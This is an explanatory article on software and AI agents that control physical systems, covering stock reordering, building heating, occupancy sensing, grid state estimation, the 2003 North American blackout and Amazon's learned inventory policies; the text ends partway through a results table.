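# AI agents that run logistics, inventory, power grids and buildings through existing equipment

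## What it means for software to run physical systems

Software runs a physical system when it reads the system's state, chooses an action towards a goal, carries out or requests that action, and then starts again with a fresh reading. A program that works this way is called an agent. In logistics, buildings and power grids, agents act through equipment that was already in place, such as a supermarket's ordering system, an office block's boilers and valves, a haulier's dispatch screen, or the switches on a power line. Shoppers find milk on the shelf and employees find the office warm at eight, but they don't see the program that placed the order or chose the temperature.

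*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle behind software control of physical systems to 1948, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener identified feedback as the mechanism by which a system regulates itself. A wider range of programs can now run inside the feedback loop, from a one-line rule to a large language model.

Engineers use the term operational technology for the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and operate equipment such as valves, motors and circuit breakers. The *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, includes industrial controls, building automation and transport systems among its examples. A shop's purchasing software hardly fits the term, since it only sends messages. But if it orders 1,600 cartons instead of 16, a lorry still delivers them, so ordering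 software belongs to the subject as much as a boiler controller does.

### Measuring, deciding, acting and checking

NIST describes a control loop as a sensor, a controller and an actuator working together. The sensor measures a physical property. The controller calculates a correction from the measurement and a setpoint, which is the target value. The actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the change. The next measurement shows whether the change worked.

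Take a small shop that sells about 12 cartons of milk a day and receives each delivery two days after ordering it; that gap is the lead time. The ordering software uses a base-stock level of 40, a target for the stock on hand plus the stock already on order. On Monday evening the records show 14 cartons in the fridge and 10 on their way. The software computes

order = 40 − (14 + 10) = 16

and sends that number to the supplier. On Tuesday the 10 cartons arrive and the shop sells 12. The evening's figures are now 12 on hand and 16 on order, so the next order is for 12, exactly what the shop sold that day. A rule that counted only the fridge would order 28 on Tuesday, because it would leave out the 16 cartons still in transit, and it would repeat the mistake every evening until the fridge overflowed. The checking step has a weakness too. The software works from till receipts and delivery notes,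 so if someone steals a carton the record stays one too high until a person counts the shelf.

An office's heating has the same form with different parts. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, describe a representative schedule: a heating setpoint of 21 °C from seven in the morning until ten at night, and about 15.6 °C outside those hours. Somebody or something must decide when to start warming the rooms. The simplest model in their review treats a room as a single store of heat:

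$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_o - T}{R} + Q$$

Here $T$ is the room temperature, $T_o$ the outdoor temperature, $C$ the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, $R$ the resistance of the walls to heat flow, and $Q$ the heat arriving from the heating system, the people and the sun. As an invented example, a small office loses 200 watts for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, needs 10 megajoules to warm by one degree, and has heating that delivers at most 10 kilowatts. If it is 5 °C outside, with nobody in and no sun, the office takes about two hours to warm from 15.6 to 21 °C, so the heating has to start at five to finish by seven. The model also predicts 18.3 °C at six. If the thermometer reads 17.5 °C then, something differs from the model, perhaps because a window was left open. If the gap persists, software that corrects itself will start the heating earlier the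 next day.

Both examples are closed-loop control if the software's decision takes effect without a person approving it and the measured result feeds into the next decision. Open-loop control acts without checking the result, like a timer that fires the boiler from five to eight whatever the temperature. Under manual control, a person does the measuring, deciding and acting.

### The layers between a decision and a motor

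A program that chooses when a building's equipment starts relies on other layers of control to open the valves. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues use as their reference a four-storey teaching building at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, where ten air-handling units (large boxes of fans, dampers and heating and cooling coils) condition the air. One unit supplies seven zones on the fourth floor, six of them classrooms. Its lowest layer of control consists of sensors and actuators, including an electronic valve that regulates the flow of hot water through the heating coil. The next layer is local controllers, many of which run a PID loop, which corrects in proportion to the present error, the accumulated error and the speed at which the error is changing. Above them, a building management system, the central software for heating, cooling, ventilation and lighting, collects sensor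 readings and sends down setpoints and schedules. Planning software, where a building has any, is the top layer and works out those setpoints and schedules.

Power grids have similar layers. Breakers and other switchgear are at the bottom, and small field computers control them on site. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system gathers the readings in a control centre. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints when needed. Some devices, such as protective relays, can act on their own programming without waiting for the centre.

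Software controls the movement of goods less directly than it controls a boiler room, where motors do the physical work. Planning software forecasts sales and sets order quantities, an ordering system sends the orders to suppliers, and warehouse software assigns each pallet to a worker, who moves it with a forklift. One advantage of having a person do this last step instead of a motor is that the person may notice when a quantity is absurd.

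Newer software mostly attaches at the top of the stack, where it changes setpoints, schedules or orders and leaves the lower layers as they were. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two advanced controllers for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Both adjusted the heat pump's thermostat setpoint. For heavier industry, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in six other countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They say large language models are typically found in the business networks at the top. Predictive models also appear lower down, but the agencies' examples there mainly involve spotting faults, forecasting maintenance and advising operators.

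Engineers have practical reasons for this arrangement. NIST estimates that operational technology lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for ordinary office IT, so new software usually has to work with old equipment that nobody plans to replace. Older controllers may also lack the memory and computing power to run additional software. And if the planning software crashes, the thermostat can keep holding the last setpoint it received.

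Designers can still choose whether software adjusts a setpoint or operates the equipment directly. Mulayim and colleagues list five trials of reinforcement learning in homes, including their own. Two changed a setpoint, two changed how far a heating valve opened, and one switched equipment on and off. A program that moves the valve directly gains finer control but loses the protection of the control loop that would otherwise move it.

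### Three kinds of decision-maker

The simplest decision-maker is a fixed rule, which maps a reading to an action that a person specified in advance, such as "order up to 40" or "start heating at five on weekdays."

Optimisers and learned policies form a second group, which calculates actions to meet a stated objective. An optimiser uses a model of the system to search for the plan that best meets the objective within the system's limits. Model predictive control, the usual form in buildings, plans over a forecast period, carries out only the first action and then plans again with new measurements. A policy is any rule, fixed or learned, that maps an observed state to an action; reinforcement learning produces one by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. For the office, the optimiser would solve the heat equation with tonight's weather forecast, while the learned policy would turn the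 temperature, the hour and the forecast directly into a command. It makes sense to group the two because they can overlap. Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between model predictive control and model-based reinforcement learning "blurry", since both rely on a model of how the building responds.

LLM agents are the newest kind. A large language model reads a description of the situation, writes out its choice as text, and calls other programs as tools to carry it out. These agents can use information that the other two kinds cannot easily take in, such as an email saying that the fourth floor will be empty on Friday. But they are less consistent. Du and Chan (2026) point out in *Large Language Models in the Loop* that the same prompt can yield different outputs and that some will be plausible but wrong. Calling the model also takes too long for the fast control loops near the motor.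 They therefore treat the model as a slow supervisor, which revises targets and limits every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller keeps the equipment stable.

Most systems in service are fixed rules, optimisers or learned policies. This is based on engineers' descriptions of normal practice, since neither of the two broad accounts cited here includes a count of installations. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe PID as the most widely adopted controller in industry, and rules and model predictive control as the traditional approaches at the supervisory layer. CISA reports that predictive models are typical from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and that language models are typical only above that. Learned policies are a small share of the systems in service, at least in homes. Before their own month-long test, Mulayim and colleagues could find only 43 days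 of peer-reviewed field trials of reinforcement learning in residential buildings.

### How much the software may do on its own

How much a program may do without human approval is separate from how it makes decisions. A one-line rule can have full control of a boiler, while a sophisticated optimiser may only print a suggestion. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an AI agent's level of autonomy is likewise a design decision, separate from its capability.

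Four degrees of authority cover most cases.

| Degree | The shop's milk order | The office's heating |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The screen lists products that are below target | The screen shows which rooms are cold |
| Recommend | The software fills in an order for 16; the manager decides whether to send it | The software proposes a five o'clock start; the building manager accepts or rejects it |
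| Act unless vetoed | The order goes out at 18:00 unless the manager changes it first | The new start time applies from midnight unless someone cancels it |
| Act alone | The order goes out, and the manager can look it up afterwards | The heating starts |

Software at the second degree is advisory, because nothing happens until a person agrees. The last two degrees are closed-loop, though a person can still override the software, replacing its decision with their own.

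In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a much finer scale of ten levels, which Shneiderman (2020) reprints and criticises in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. Shneiderman objects that a single line from human to machine implies that every gain in automation takes away some human control. He argues that people who ride in lifts or use automatic cameras enjoy a great deal of automation and still think of themselves as operating the device. His point also holds for buildings. An office where software runs the heating and anyone can turn a dial to warm their own room for two hours has both more automation and more human control than one with a locked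 thermostat. The four degrees are best read as describing who must act before a given command takes effect, not how much influence people have overall.

Software can also have different levels of authority within one system. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) presents a prototype for directing operations at a mine, in which the operator can choose between suggestion, approval and automatic action separately for each type of situation and each agent. The software can act automatically only on reversible steps that someone has authorised beforehand, and anything irreversible or critical to safety goes to a human dispatcher. In the prototype, only the settings enforce these limits; an independent layer of safety rules exists only in the wider design. A shop could similarly let its software send any order below 50 cartons and hold larger ones for the manager.

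Owners often increase the software's control in steps. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a cooling installation where the new software at first only monitored, while the existing building management system kept control and the PID loops did not change. Later, the software forecast conditions and suggested setpoint changes, which reached the plant through the building's standard control loops.

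### Why a physical action differs from an office one

The most basic difference is that the results of a decision take time to appear. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is visible as soon as someone looks, but milk ordered on Monday arrives on Wednesday, and a heating start time chosen at midnight proves right or wrong at seven. The software may make several more decisions before it has the results of the earlier ones. Software that controls equipment such as motors directly has the opposite problem, because it may have little time to respond. NIST describes operational technology as generally time-critical and says some systems cannot tolerate a late or irregular response, which office IT usually can.

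Physical actions are also harder to undo. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts a coding agent, whose changes can be reversed through the version history, with an agent whose commands to an industrial chemical process cannot be reversed. Most cases in shops and buildings fall somewhere between. A manager can cancel an order until the lorry leaves and lower a setpoint at any time, but cannot recover the gas that heated an empty floor overnight. Restarting the system, a common fix for office computers, may not be an option either. NIST warns that a restart can interrupt a continuous process and that operators must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead.

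Software cannot change the physical limits of equipment. The office in the example needs two hours to warm up because its heating delivers 10 kilowatts, and a command to warm it in twenty minutes would not make it faster. Equipment can carry out other commands that damage it. A heat pump that restarts every few minutes wears out, and a power line that carries too much current overheats. Engineers therefore put interlocks and fallback controllers between the software and the machinery. Interlocks block dangerous actions whatever command the software sends, and fallback controllers take over when the main controller fails.

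Many of the people affected never chose to use the system and may not know that it exists. The occupants of the Indiana house could at least complain, and did so three times during the month when the learned controller ran their heating. A visitor in a cold waiting room has nobody obvious to tell, and a household at the far end of a power line has even less connection with the program that affects it. The effects can also spread widely. In an example from NIST's guide, a failure in the microwave links that carry a grid's SCADA traffic could leave operators unable to monitor or control a large generating unit, which then goes offline. A transmission substation loses power, the imbalance spreads, and the resulting blackout reaches water treatment works and gas producers that had no part in the original fault.

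## How the software learns the state of stock, rooms and power lines

Software estimates the state of a shelf, room or power line from till, sensor and meter data, some of which is late or wrong. It bases all its later decisions on that estimate. An ordering program with a correct rule but a wrong stock figure will order the wrong amount every evening, and checking the rule won't reveal the mistake.

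### Stock records and why they drift

A stock record is a running sum:

record tonight = record last night + goods received − goods sold

More errors arise in tracking the stock on shelves. Theft leaves the recorded count too high until somebody counts the stock. The same happens when staff throw away a spoiled carton without scanning it, or record a delivery of 11 cartons as the 12 listed on the supplier's note. If a cashier sells four flavours of yoghurt but scans the strawberry one four times, all four records become wrong. A jar in the wrong aisle is still in the shop, but customers who look for it in its usual place won't find it.

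Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, compared records with physical counts in 11 stores of a British supermarket chain. Of about 140,000 records, 64.7% were wrong: 39.4% showed more stock than the store had, and 25.3% showed less. Nine in ten records were within 10 units of the count. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, found 65% of nearly 370,000 records wrong in 37 stores of one American retailer. Error rates can be lower, as in the audits of an American clothing chain that Rekik and colleagues cite, where about 80% of records were right.

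The paper also summarises earlier work on what causes errors in stock records. In five stores of a global chain, Chuang and Oliva (2015) found that losses from the shelf and the back room mattered far more than mistakes at the till. Rinehart (1960) studied a US government supply depot and traced about 80% of its discrepancies to the procedure meant to correct them. In the British stores, errors were larger for products with more stock, more frequent deliveries or a short shelf life. They were slightly smaller for products on promotion, perhaps because staff watch those more closely.

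A record that is too low leads to unnecessary orders, which for milk means waste. A record that is too high can be worse because it can stop orders altogether. Suppose a shop aims to have three jars of capers, counting those on order, and someone steals all three. The record still shows 3, so the software orders 3 − 3 = 0. Nobody can buy capers, so no sale lowers the record, and the software orders none the next evening either. Researchers call this inventory freezing. A small error is enough to freeze a slow-selling product, and in the British audit the median overstatement was three units.

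Rekik and colleagues tested how correcting stock records affects sales by having all the stock recounted in one of two similar city-centre convenience stores, about six months after a full count in both. They tracked 5,657 products for two months before and after the recount. Sales fell in both stores, but less in the recounted one, and the difference was about 11% of average sales. All of it came from products whose records had been too high, as would be expected from freezing. This breakdown is less certain than the overall figure, because the regression behind it doesn't control for each product's earlier sales, and fast sellers tend to have larger record errors. The 11% comes from a single pair of stores, so a local event near either one could have affected it. In a simulation, DeHoratius and Raman estimated the sales lost to freezing at about 1%, which they thought was too low.

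### Demand that the till never recorded

Even accurate records don't show unmet demand. If a shop runs out of milk at two in the afternoon, the till has no record of the milk customers would have bought after that. Software that treats sales as demand will forecast and order too little, and the shop will run out again.

If the till records the time of each sale, the correction is simple. Say the shop sold 9 cartons before the fridge emptied at 14:00, and on days with plenty of stock 60% of the milk sells by then. The estimate of that day's demand is 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15. With daily totals only, the software needs some statistics. On a day with cartons left over, demand equalled sales. On a day when the shop sold out, demand was at least as high as sales. The software looks for the average demand λ that makes the whole set of days most likely:

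$$L(\lambda) = \prod_{\text{stock left}} P(D = s_t)\;\times \prod_{\text{sold out}} P(D \ge s_t)$$

Here $D$ is a day's demand and $s_t$ is what the shop sold on day $t$. In an invented week, the shop sold 13, 10, 14 and 11 cartons on four days with stock left, and sold out at 10 cartons on each of the other three. Average sales are 11.1 cartons a day. Leaving out the sold-out days raises the average to 12, which is still too low because busy days are the most likely to sell out. If demand follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for customers who arrive independently at a steady rate, the formula gives about 12.8. None of these methods is exact. Some people who find no semi-skimmed milk buy whole milk instead, so a shortage of one product inflates the apparent demand for another.

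Both corrections also rely on the stock record to identify the days when the shelf was empty. The record for the stolen capers shows three jars in stock and no sales, so the software counts each day as one with no demand, and its forecast falls towards zero.

A long run of days without a sale can be a sign that a product is missing from the shelf. The average product in the British data sold about 1.9 units a day in each store. Under the same Poisson model, such a product has about a 15% chance of selling nothing on a given day and about a 0.3% chance of selling nothing for three days in a row, so after three days it is worth sending someone to look. A product that sells one unit a week needs more than four weeks of zeros before the probability falls to 1%. Rekik and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Chuang, Oliva and Liu (2016) used runs of zeros to trigger counts of eight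 frozen products, and sales rose.

### Working out whether anyone is in a room

A building doesn't record each person who enters a room, so its software infers occupancy from the effects of people being there. *Smarter Buildings, Smarter Savings* (Volent and Vangilder, 2026) describes a trial that combined infrared, light and sound sensors, signals from wireless devices, and measurements of air quality, including carbon dioxide, in a Californian university building and a small office.

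Each occupancy signal has different errors. An infrared motion sensor misses someone sitting still, so installers usually make it wait some minutes before it reports the room empty, which leaves the room marked as occupied for that long after people leave. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth detect devices, so a person with a phone and a laptop may count as two and a visitor whose phone is off as none. Their signals also pass through walls, so devices in the next room may be counted. A door counter adds arrivals and subtracts departures, so any mistake stays in the total, as in a stock record, until something resets it, typically at night. Cameras count heads directly but can't see behind a pillar or in the dark.

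Carbon dioxide allows a rough count of people. Once the air has settled, the number of people is

$$N = \frac{q\,(c_{in} - c_{out})}{g}$$

where $q$ is the flow of fresh air, $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ are the indoor and outdoor concentrations, and $g$ is what one person breathes out, about 0.005 litres of the gas a second for desk work. With 40 litres of fresh air a second, 800 parts per million indoors and 420 outdoors, the answer is three people. But in a room of 60 cubic metres with that ventilation, the concentration takes about 25 minutes to make two-thirds of its move to a new level. A short meeting may be over before the sensor shows it clearly.

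An accuracy percentage means little unless the buyer knows how often the room is occupied. If people use a meeting room for two hours out of ten, a sensor that always reports "empty" is right 80% of the time but never detects anyone. A buyer needs to know what share of occupied time the sensor reports as occupied and what share of empty time it reports as empty, preferably from a comparison with a person's count in the same kind of room. Trials of heating software often don't measure this. The Californian trial recorded electricity use minute by minute, which can't show how often the software mistook an occupied room for an empty one. Volent and Vangilder report that the software resolved earlier comfort complaints, which is weak evidence that serious misses were rare, but the trial left out the system's most aggressive energy-saving mode.

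The two mistakes have unequal costs. If the software treats an empty room as occupied, it wastes some energy. If it treats an occupied room as empty, people sit in the cold or in stale air and may stop trusting the system. Let $c_w$ be the cost of the waste, $c_m$ the cost of missing someone, and $p$ the probability that someone is there. The software should treat the room as occupied when

$$p > \frac{c_w}{c_w + c_m}$$

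If heating an empty room for an hour costs 20 pence, and the owner values the discomfort of an hour in an unheated room at £2, the software should cut the heating only when it is more than about 91% sure that the room is empty. The Californian system also had a standby state between occupied and unoccupied. When people seemed to have left, it first let the temperature drift a little further than usual, which limited the discomfort if they were still there.

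The same data also reveal people's movements. A carbon dioxide sensor in a one-person office shows when its occupant arrives, goes to lunch and leaves. Wi-Fi logs can identify a particular phone and trace it from room to room, and a thermostat's motion sensor at home shows when the house is empty. A heating system usually needs only the number of people in a room, and often only whether anyone is there. The sensor can count people itself and send only the count, and the system can delete the device identifiers.

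### Estimating the state of a power grid

Grid operators have a better model because electricity obeys exact physical laws. They describe a grid by the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Each voltage has a size and an angle, which is its timing relative to a reference. From these voltages and a correct map of the network, they can calculate the flow on every line. A program called a state estimator finds the set of voltages that best fits all the meter readings.

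The usual method is weighted least squares. Suppose there are $m$ readings $z_1 \dots z_m$, and let $h_i(x)$ be the value that meter $i$ ought to show if the grid were in state $x$. The estimator searches for the state that minimises

$$J(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left(z_i - h_i(x)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The software squares the difference between each reading and its expected value, divides by the square of that meter's typical error $\sigma_i$, and adds up the results. This division gives precise meters more influence than crude ones.

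In an invented example, one line brings power to a substation and two lines, B and C, carry it away. Losses are negligible and each meter has a typical error of 1 megawatt. The meters read 100 megawatts in, 62 out on B and 51 out on C, so 13 more megawatts seem to leave than arrive. The best fit splits the difference equally, adjusting each reading by 4.3 megawatts. Adjustments that far above the typical error show that something is wrong, but the three readings can't show which meter is at fault. A fourth meter at the far end of line C reads 40, which with the 62 on B nearly matches the 100 coming in, so the faulty meter is the one on C that reads 51.

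| Meter | Reading (MW) | Best fit (MW) | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming line | 100 | 103 | 4.7 |
| Line B | 62 | 59 | 4.7 |
| Line C, near end | 51 | 44 | 9.0 |
| Line C, far end | 40 | 44 | 5.2 |

The last column comes from a standard two-step test set out in *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022). The estimator first compares $J$ with a limit from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how large such a sum gets when meters make only ordinary errors. Here $J$ is 83 and the limit, at 95% confidence, is about 6. The estimator then divides each meter's residual (the gap between reading and best fit) by the gap's expected size, and flags the meter with the largest result if that exceeds 3. Here that is the near-end meter on line C. The program can drop or correct that reading, as *Linear State Estimation and Bad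 Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) explains, and run the estimate again. Without that reading, the fit is 100.7 in, 61.3 out on B and 39.3 out on C, and $J$ falls to 1.3, well within its limit.

The chi-squared test for bad readings needs more meters than the minimum required to estimate the grid's state, and an accurate model of the network. *pandapower* (2017), which describes an open-source program for modelling grids, warns that an estimator may fail to reach a solution when the data include bad readings, and that a failed chi-squared test can also mean that the network model doesn't match the measurements. If the model still includes a line that has disconnected, working meters will appear to be wrong.

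### The blackout of August 2003

That mismatch disabled an estimator on 14 August 2003, the day of a blackout that cut power to an area with about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute. The two most important organisations that day were FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio, and MISO, a regional coordinator that was supposed to watch over FirstEnergy and its neighbours.

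At about 12:15 MISO's estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large error, because a line in another utility's area was out of service and the model still showed it in use. An analyst corrected this and had a good solution by 13:00. While troubleshooting he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Colleagues discovered this around 14:40, but by then another line had hit a tree and disconnected. The model still showed that line in use too, and the estimator failed again. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service, and a phone call twenty minutes later established that it wasn't. The estimator and the program that tests what would happen if a given line were lost next were fully back at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

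Separately, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled on one event shortly after 14:14, and new data piled up behind it. The system had no alarm to warn operators that this software had failed. The main server failed at 14:41, the alarm program moved to the backup server still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. While both servers were down, operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three, and the pens on the paper charts drew a flat line at the last valid value. IT staff restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but they didn't check with the control room, and the alarms still weren't working.

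Meanwhile the rest of the system kept collecting valid readings, and the operators could have checked the displays by hand if they had known that the alarms had failed. Instead they took the silence to mean that all was well, and dismissed a neighbouring utility's call about a line that had briefly tripped. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, though none was carrying more than its rated load. By 15:46 the only remaining remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody did so, and it may already have been too late. The loss of one more line at 16:06 set off the cascade.

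The software failures took away warnings that might have prompted someone to act in the hour when action could still have helped, but they didn't bring down those lines. The Task Force lists poor tree-trimming and operators' weak understanding of their own system among the causes. FirstEnergy also didn't routinely run what-if tests, even when its computers worked.

Losing an estimator for a while is fairly common and usually harmless. NERC, which sets North American grid reliability standards, counted 103 reported losses of the estimator or the what-if program over three years in its *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021). These made up 47% of all reported control-system failures. None of the failures cut power to customers. The reported number fell sharply over the period, but NERC thinks utilities had stopped reporting partial failures after a rule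 change in 2019. The loss in Ohio was dangerous because the grid was deteriorating at the same time and operators didn't realise that their alarms had also failed.

### Stuck, missing and inconsistent readings

Software can detect a stuck sensor by comparing how much its readings have varied recently with how much they normally vary. Temperature, flow and voltage readings usually fluctuate in the last digit, so a room that reads exactly 20.4 °C for six hours while the heating starts and stops probably has a broken thermometer. The software should also store the time of each measurement with its value, because a display that keeps showing the last number looks just like a working one, as FirstEnergy's charts did.

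How long a reading stays usable depends on how fast the real quantity can change. The example office from the previous section, at 21 °C with the heating off and 5 °C outside, cools by about 1.1 °C in the first hour. If its thermometer stops reporting, the software can estimate the temperature from the heat model for half an hour without much risk, but not all night. On a grid, a line can disconnect in a fraction of a second, so data a few minutes old may no longer match the network.

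The software can detect inconsistent readings by comparing them with a second sensor, a physical law or a model's prediction. If a shop that normally sells 12 cartons a day records a delivery of 40 and then no sales for two days, the record is probably wrong or the shelf is empty. These comparisons catch accidental errors better than sabotage, because someone who falsifies several readings at once can make them agree.

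When software detects that a reading may be wrong, it should stop relying on it. It can use an estimate with a wider margin of error instead, and make whichever assumption would do less harm if wrong, such as that the room is occupied or that the capers need a count before the next order. If the problem lasts until the estimate is too unreliable to use, the software should hand control to the simpler fallback controller and tell a person which reading failed and when. The alarm system also needs monitoring. A separate program can check for a signal from it every minute and sound its own warning when none arrives. After a restart, staff can send a test alarm and ask the control room whether it appeared. FirstEnergy's IT staff didn't do this at 15:08.

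## Reordering stock before it runs out

A shop has to reorder a product before it runs out, because customers keep buying while the delivery is on its way. The milk example assumed a target of 40 cartons, including those on order. Retailers need such a target for every product, and researchers worked out how to calculate one long before anyone trained a neural network to place orders.

### A target set by two costs

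Being one unit short costs a shop something, usually the profit on a lost sale. Having one unit left over also costs something: storage, money tied up in stock, or the whole purchase price if the product spoils. Call these costs $p$ and $h$. Suppose the current target is $S$ and the owner considers raising it by one. If demand $D$ turns out to be higher than $S$, the extra unit saves $p$. If not, it costs $h$. Raising the target therefore pays as long as

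$$p \cdot P(D > S) > h \cdot P(D \le S)$$

At the best target the two sides are equal, which gives

$$P(D \le S) = \frac{p}{p+h}$$

The fraction on the right is the critical fractile, the probability with which the stock should cover all the demand. If a missing unit costs four times as much as a surplus one, the fractile is 0.8. If it costs nineteen times as much, the fractile is 0.95. This $S$ is the base-stock level from the milk example, and the order follows from it as before, except that it can't fall below zero:

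$$\text{order} = \max\left(S - (\text{stock on hand} + \text{stock on order}),\ 0\right)$$

For example, customers want 20 units of a product a day on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and each day's demand is independent of the others. The software orders every morning and deliveries take four days. The stock on hand and on order, including this morning's order, must last until tomorrow's order arrives, so it must cover five days of demand. Demand over five days averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of √(5 × 6²) = 13.4, because the variances of independent days add up. If demand roughly follows a normal distribution, a fractile of 0.8 is 0.84 standard deviations above the average, which gives a target of 111 units. A fractile of 0.95 gives a target of 122. With 70 units already on hand and on order, the software orders 41 to reach the first target or 52 to reach the second.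 The 11 extra units reduce the chance of running short from 20% to 5%.

Errors in the stock record carry over into this formula. If theft has left the record 30 units too high, the software subtracts 100 instead of 70 and orders 11 instead of 41. The real total then never rises above 81, so the shop can sell at most 81 units in any five days. Customers want about 100, so it loses roughly a fifth of its sales.

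The formula also assumes that a customer who finds the shelf empty will wait for the next delivery. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which only 15% to 23% of customers were willing to wait. When the rest buy elsewhere, the rule can order too much. Suppose the shelf is empty and the 70 units on order all arrive on the morning of the fourth day. The shop loses about 60 sales in the first three days. The rule still orders 41 units on the first morning, when the shop didn't need to order any, so on the evening of the fifth day the shop has about 71 units left instead of the 11 it was aiming for. The base-stock rule makes this mistake because it counts the units on their way but ignores when they will arrive. Earlier research cited in the paper found that even ordering the same quantity every time can work better when lead times are long and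 sales are lost.

### Training a policy on old sales

Retailers usually apply the classical rule in two steps, forecasting demand and then calculating the order. A learned policy can replace both steps with a neural network that takes in past sales, price, season, stock and orders in transit, and outputs the quantity to order. Training it in real stores would be slow and expensive, so engineers use a simulator.

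Stock control suits simulation unusually well because demand, prices and lead times mostly don't depend on what the software decides. Ordering 41 units instead of 11 on Monday changes the stock level but hardly changes how many people want the product on Thursday. A program can therefore replay last year's demand and work out what the stock level would have been under any other ordering rule. For each week, it adds the deliveries due, sells the smaller of demand and stock, records the revenue, gets an order from the rule and subtracts the cost. The Chinese online retailer JD.com replays old demand and deliveries in a similar way, and *ORPR* describes how its simulator also applies suppliers' minimum order sizes.

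Madeka and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, used weekly data on 80,000 products from April 2017 to August 2019. They first had to estimate the demand that stockouts had hidden. An online shop has a clue that a till lacks, which is the number of people who looked at the product's page:

demand = sales while in stock + (share of views that lead to a sale × views while out of stock)

If 5% of views normally lead to a sale and 60 people looked at the page after the product ran out, the correction adds 3 units. The correction will be too small if the website shows unavailable products to fewer people.

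In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training program uses only the simulator's results. It tries slightly different orders, checks which ones earned more, and adjusts the policy towards them. This takes many attempts because a lucky week can make a bad order look good. Each step of a stock simulation is simple arithmetic, so a program can instead calculate how much the final profit would change if an earlier order were slightly larger. Madeka and colleagues used this method, which they call DirectBackprop and other researchers call a differentiable simulator.

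A hypothetical product costs £6 and sells for £10. In a replay where the shelf runs empty after a delivery, one more unit in that delivery would have earned £4. In a replay where the extra unit is still unsold at the end, and leftover stock has no value, it would have lost £6. The program traces these gains and losses back to the network's parameters, averages them over many products and adjusts the parameters to increase profit. In this simple case, the adjustments stop when the gains and losses balance, which is the same condition that defines the critical fractile. The network can also find that balance in situations the formula doesn't cover, such as an empty shelf with a large delivery three days away.

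Since old demand doesn't depend on the new orders, one set of histories can test many policies. Madeka and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the replay's estimate of average total reward per product is within

$$(R^{max} - R^{min})\,T\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\Theta|/\delta)}{2|\mathcal{A}|}}$$

of the true value for every one of $|\Theta|$ candidate policies. Here $T$ is the number of periods, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of products, and $R^{max} - R^{min}$ is the range of reward possible in one period. Four times as many products halve the error. The proof assumes that the histories of different products are independent, which is optimistic. A heatwave or a recession affects thousands of products at once, so 80,000 histories contain less information than their number suggests.

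### Amazon's trials and what followed

Madeka and colleagues trained their policy on the first 104 weeks of data and tested it on 19 later weeks. They scored each rule by its profit, as a percentage of the profit possible with perfect knowledge of the future. Starting from the stock that a standard base-stock rule would have left, the learned policy scored 79% and the standard rule scored 65%. A simple modification of the standard rule, which adjusted its target for each product's lead time, scored 74%. Fixing this known weakness therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the learned policy's gain over the standard rule.

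Amazon Science, the company's research website, describes earlier randomised trials in which algorithms ordered some media products, with people able to override them, while other products stayed under traditional management. To test the learned policy, Amazon randomly divided 10,000 products between it and the existing system for 26 weeks. Stock fell by about 12%, give or take 6 percentage points, and revenue didn't change measurably. Random assignment makes this good evidence because nobody could assign the easy products to the new software.

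The simulator assumed that suppliers always delivered everything, a gap that Madeka and colleagues acknowledged. In practice, as Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023) describe in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, an order for 100 units may bring only 75 or arrive in several shipments over different weeks, and a separate program may round the order up to the supplier's minimum. They trained a second network on purchase orders for 250,000 products to predict these arrivals, and built it into the simulator. In a replay with these more realistic deliveries, a policy trained on the old assumption earned about 10% more than a base-stock rule, while one trained on the new predictions earned about 18% more than the rule.

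They also report three randomised trials against the retailer's existing base-stock system, each covering thousands of products for several months.

| Trial | Deliveries assumed in training | Stock | Quantity ordered | Sales | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete, in one shipment | −15.2% | +31.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| 2 | Partial and split | +11.1% | −7.2% | +3.4% | +3.5% |
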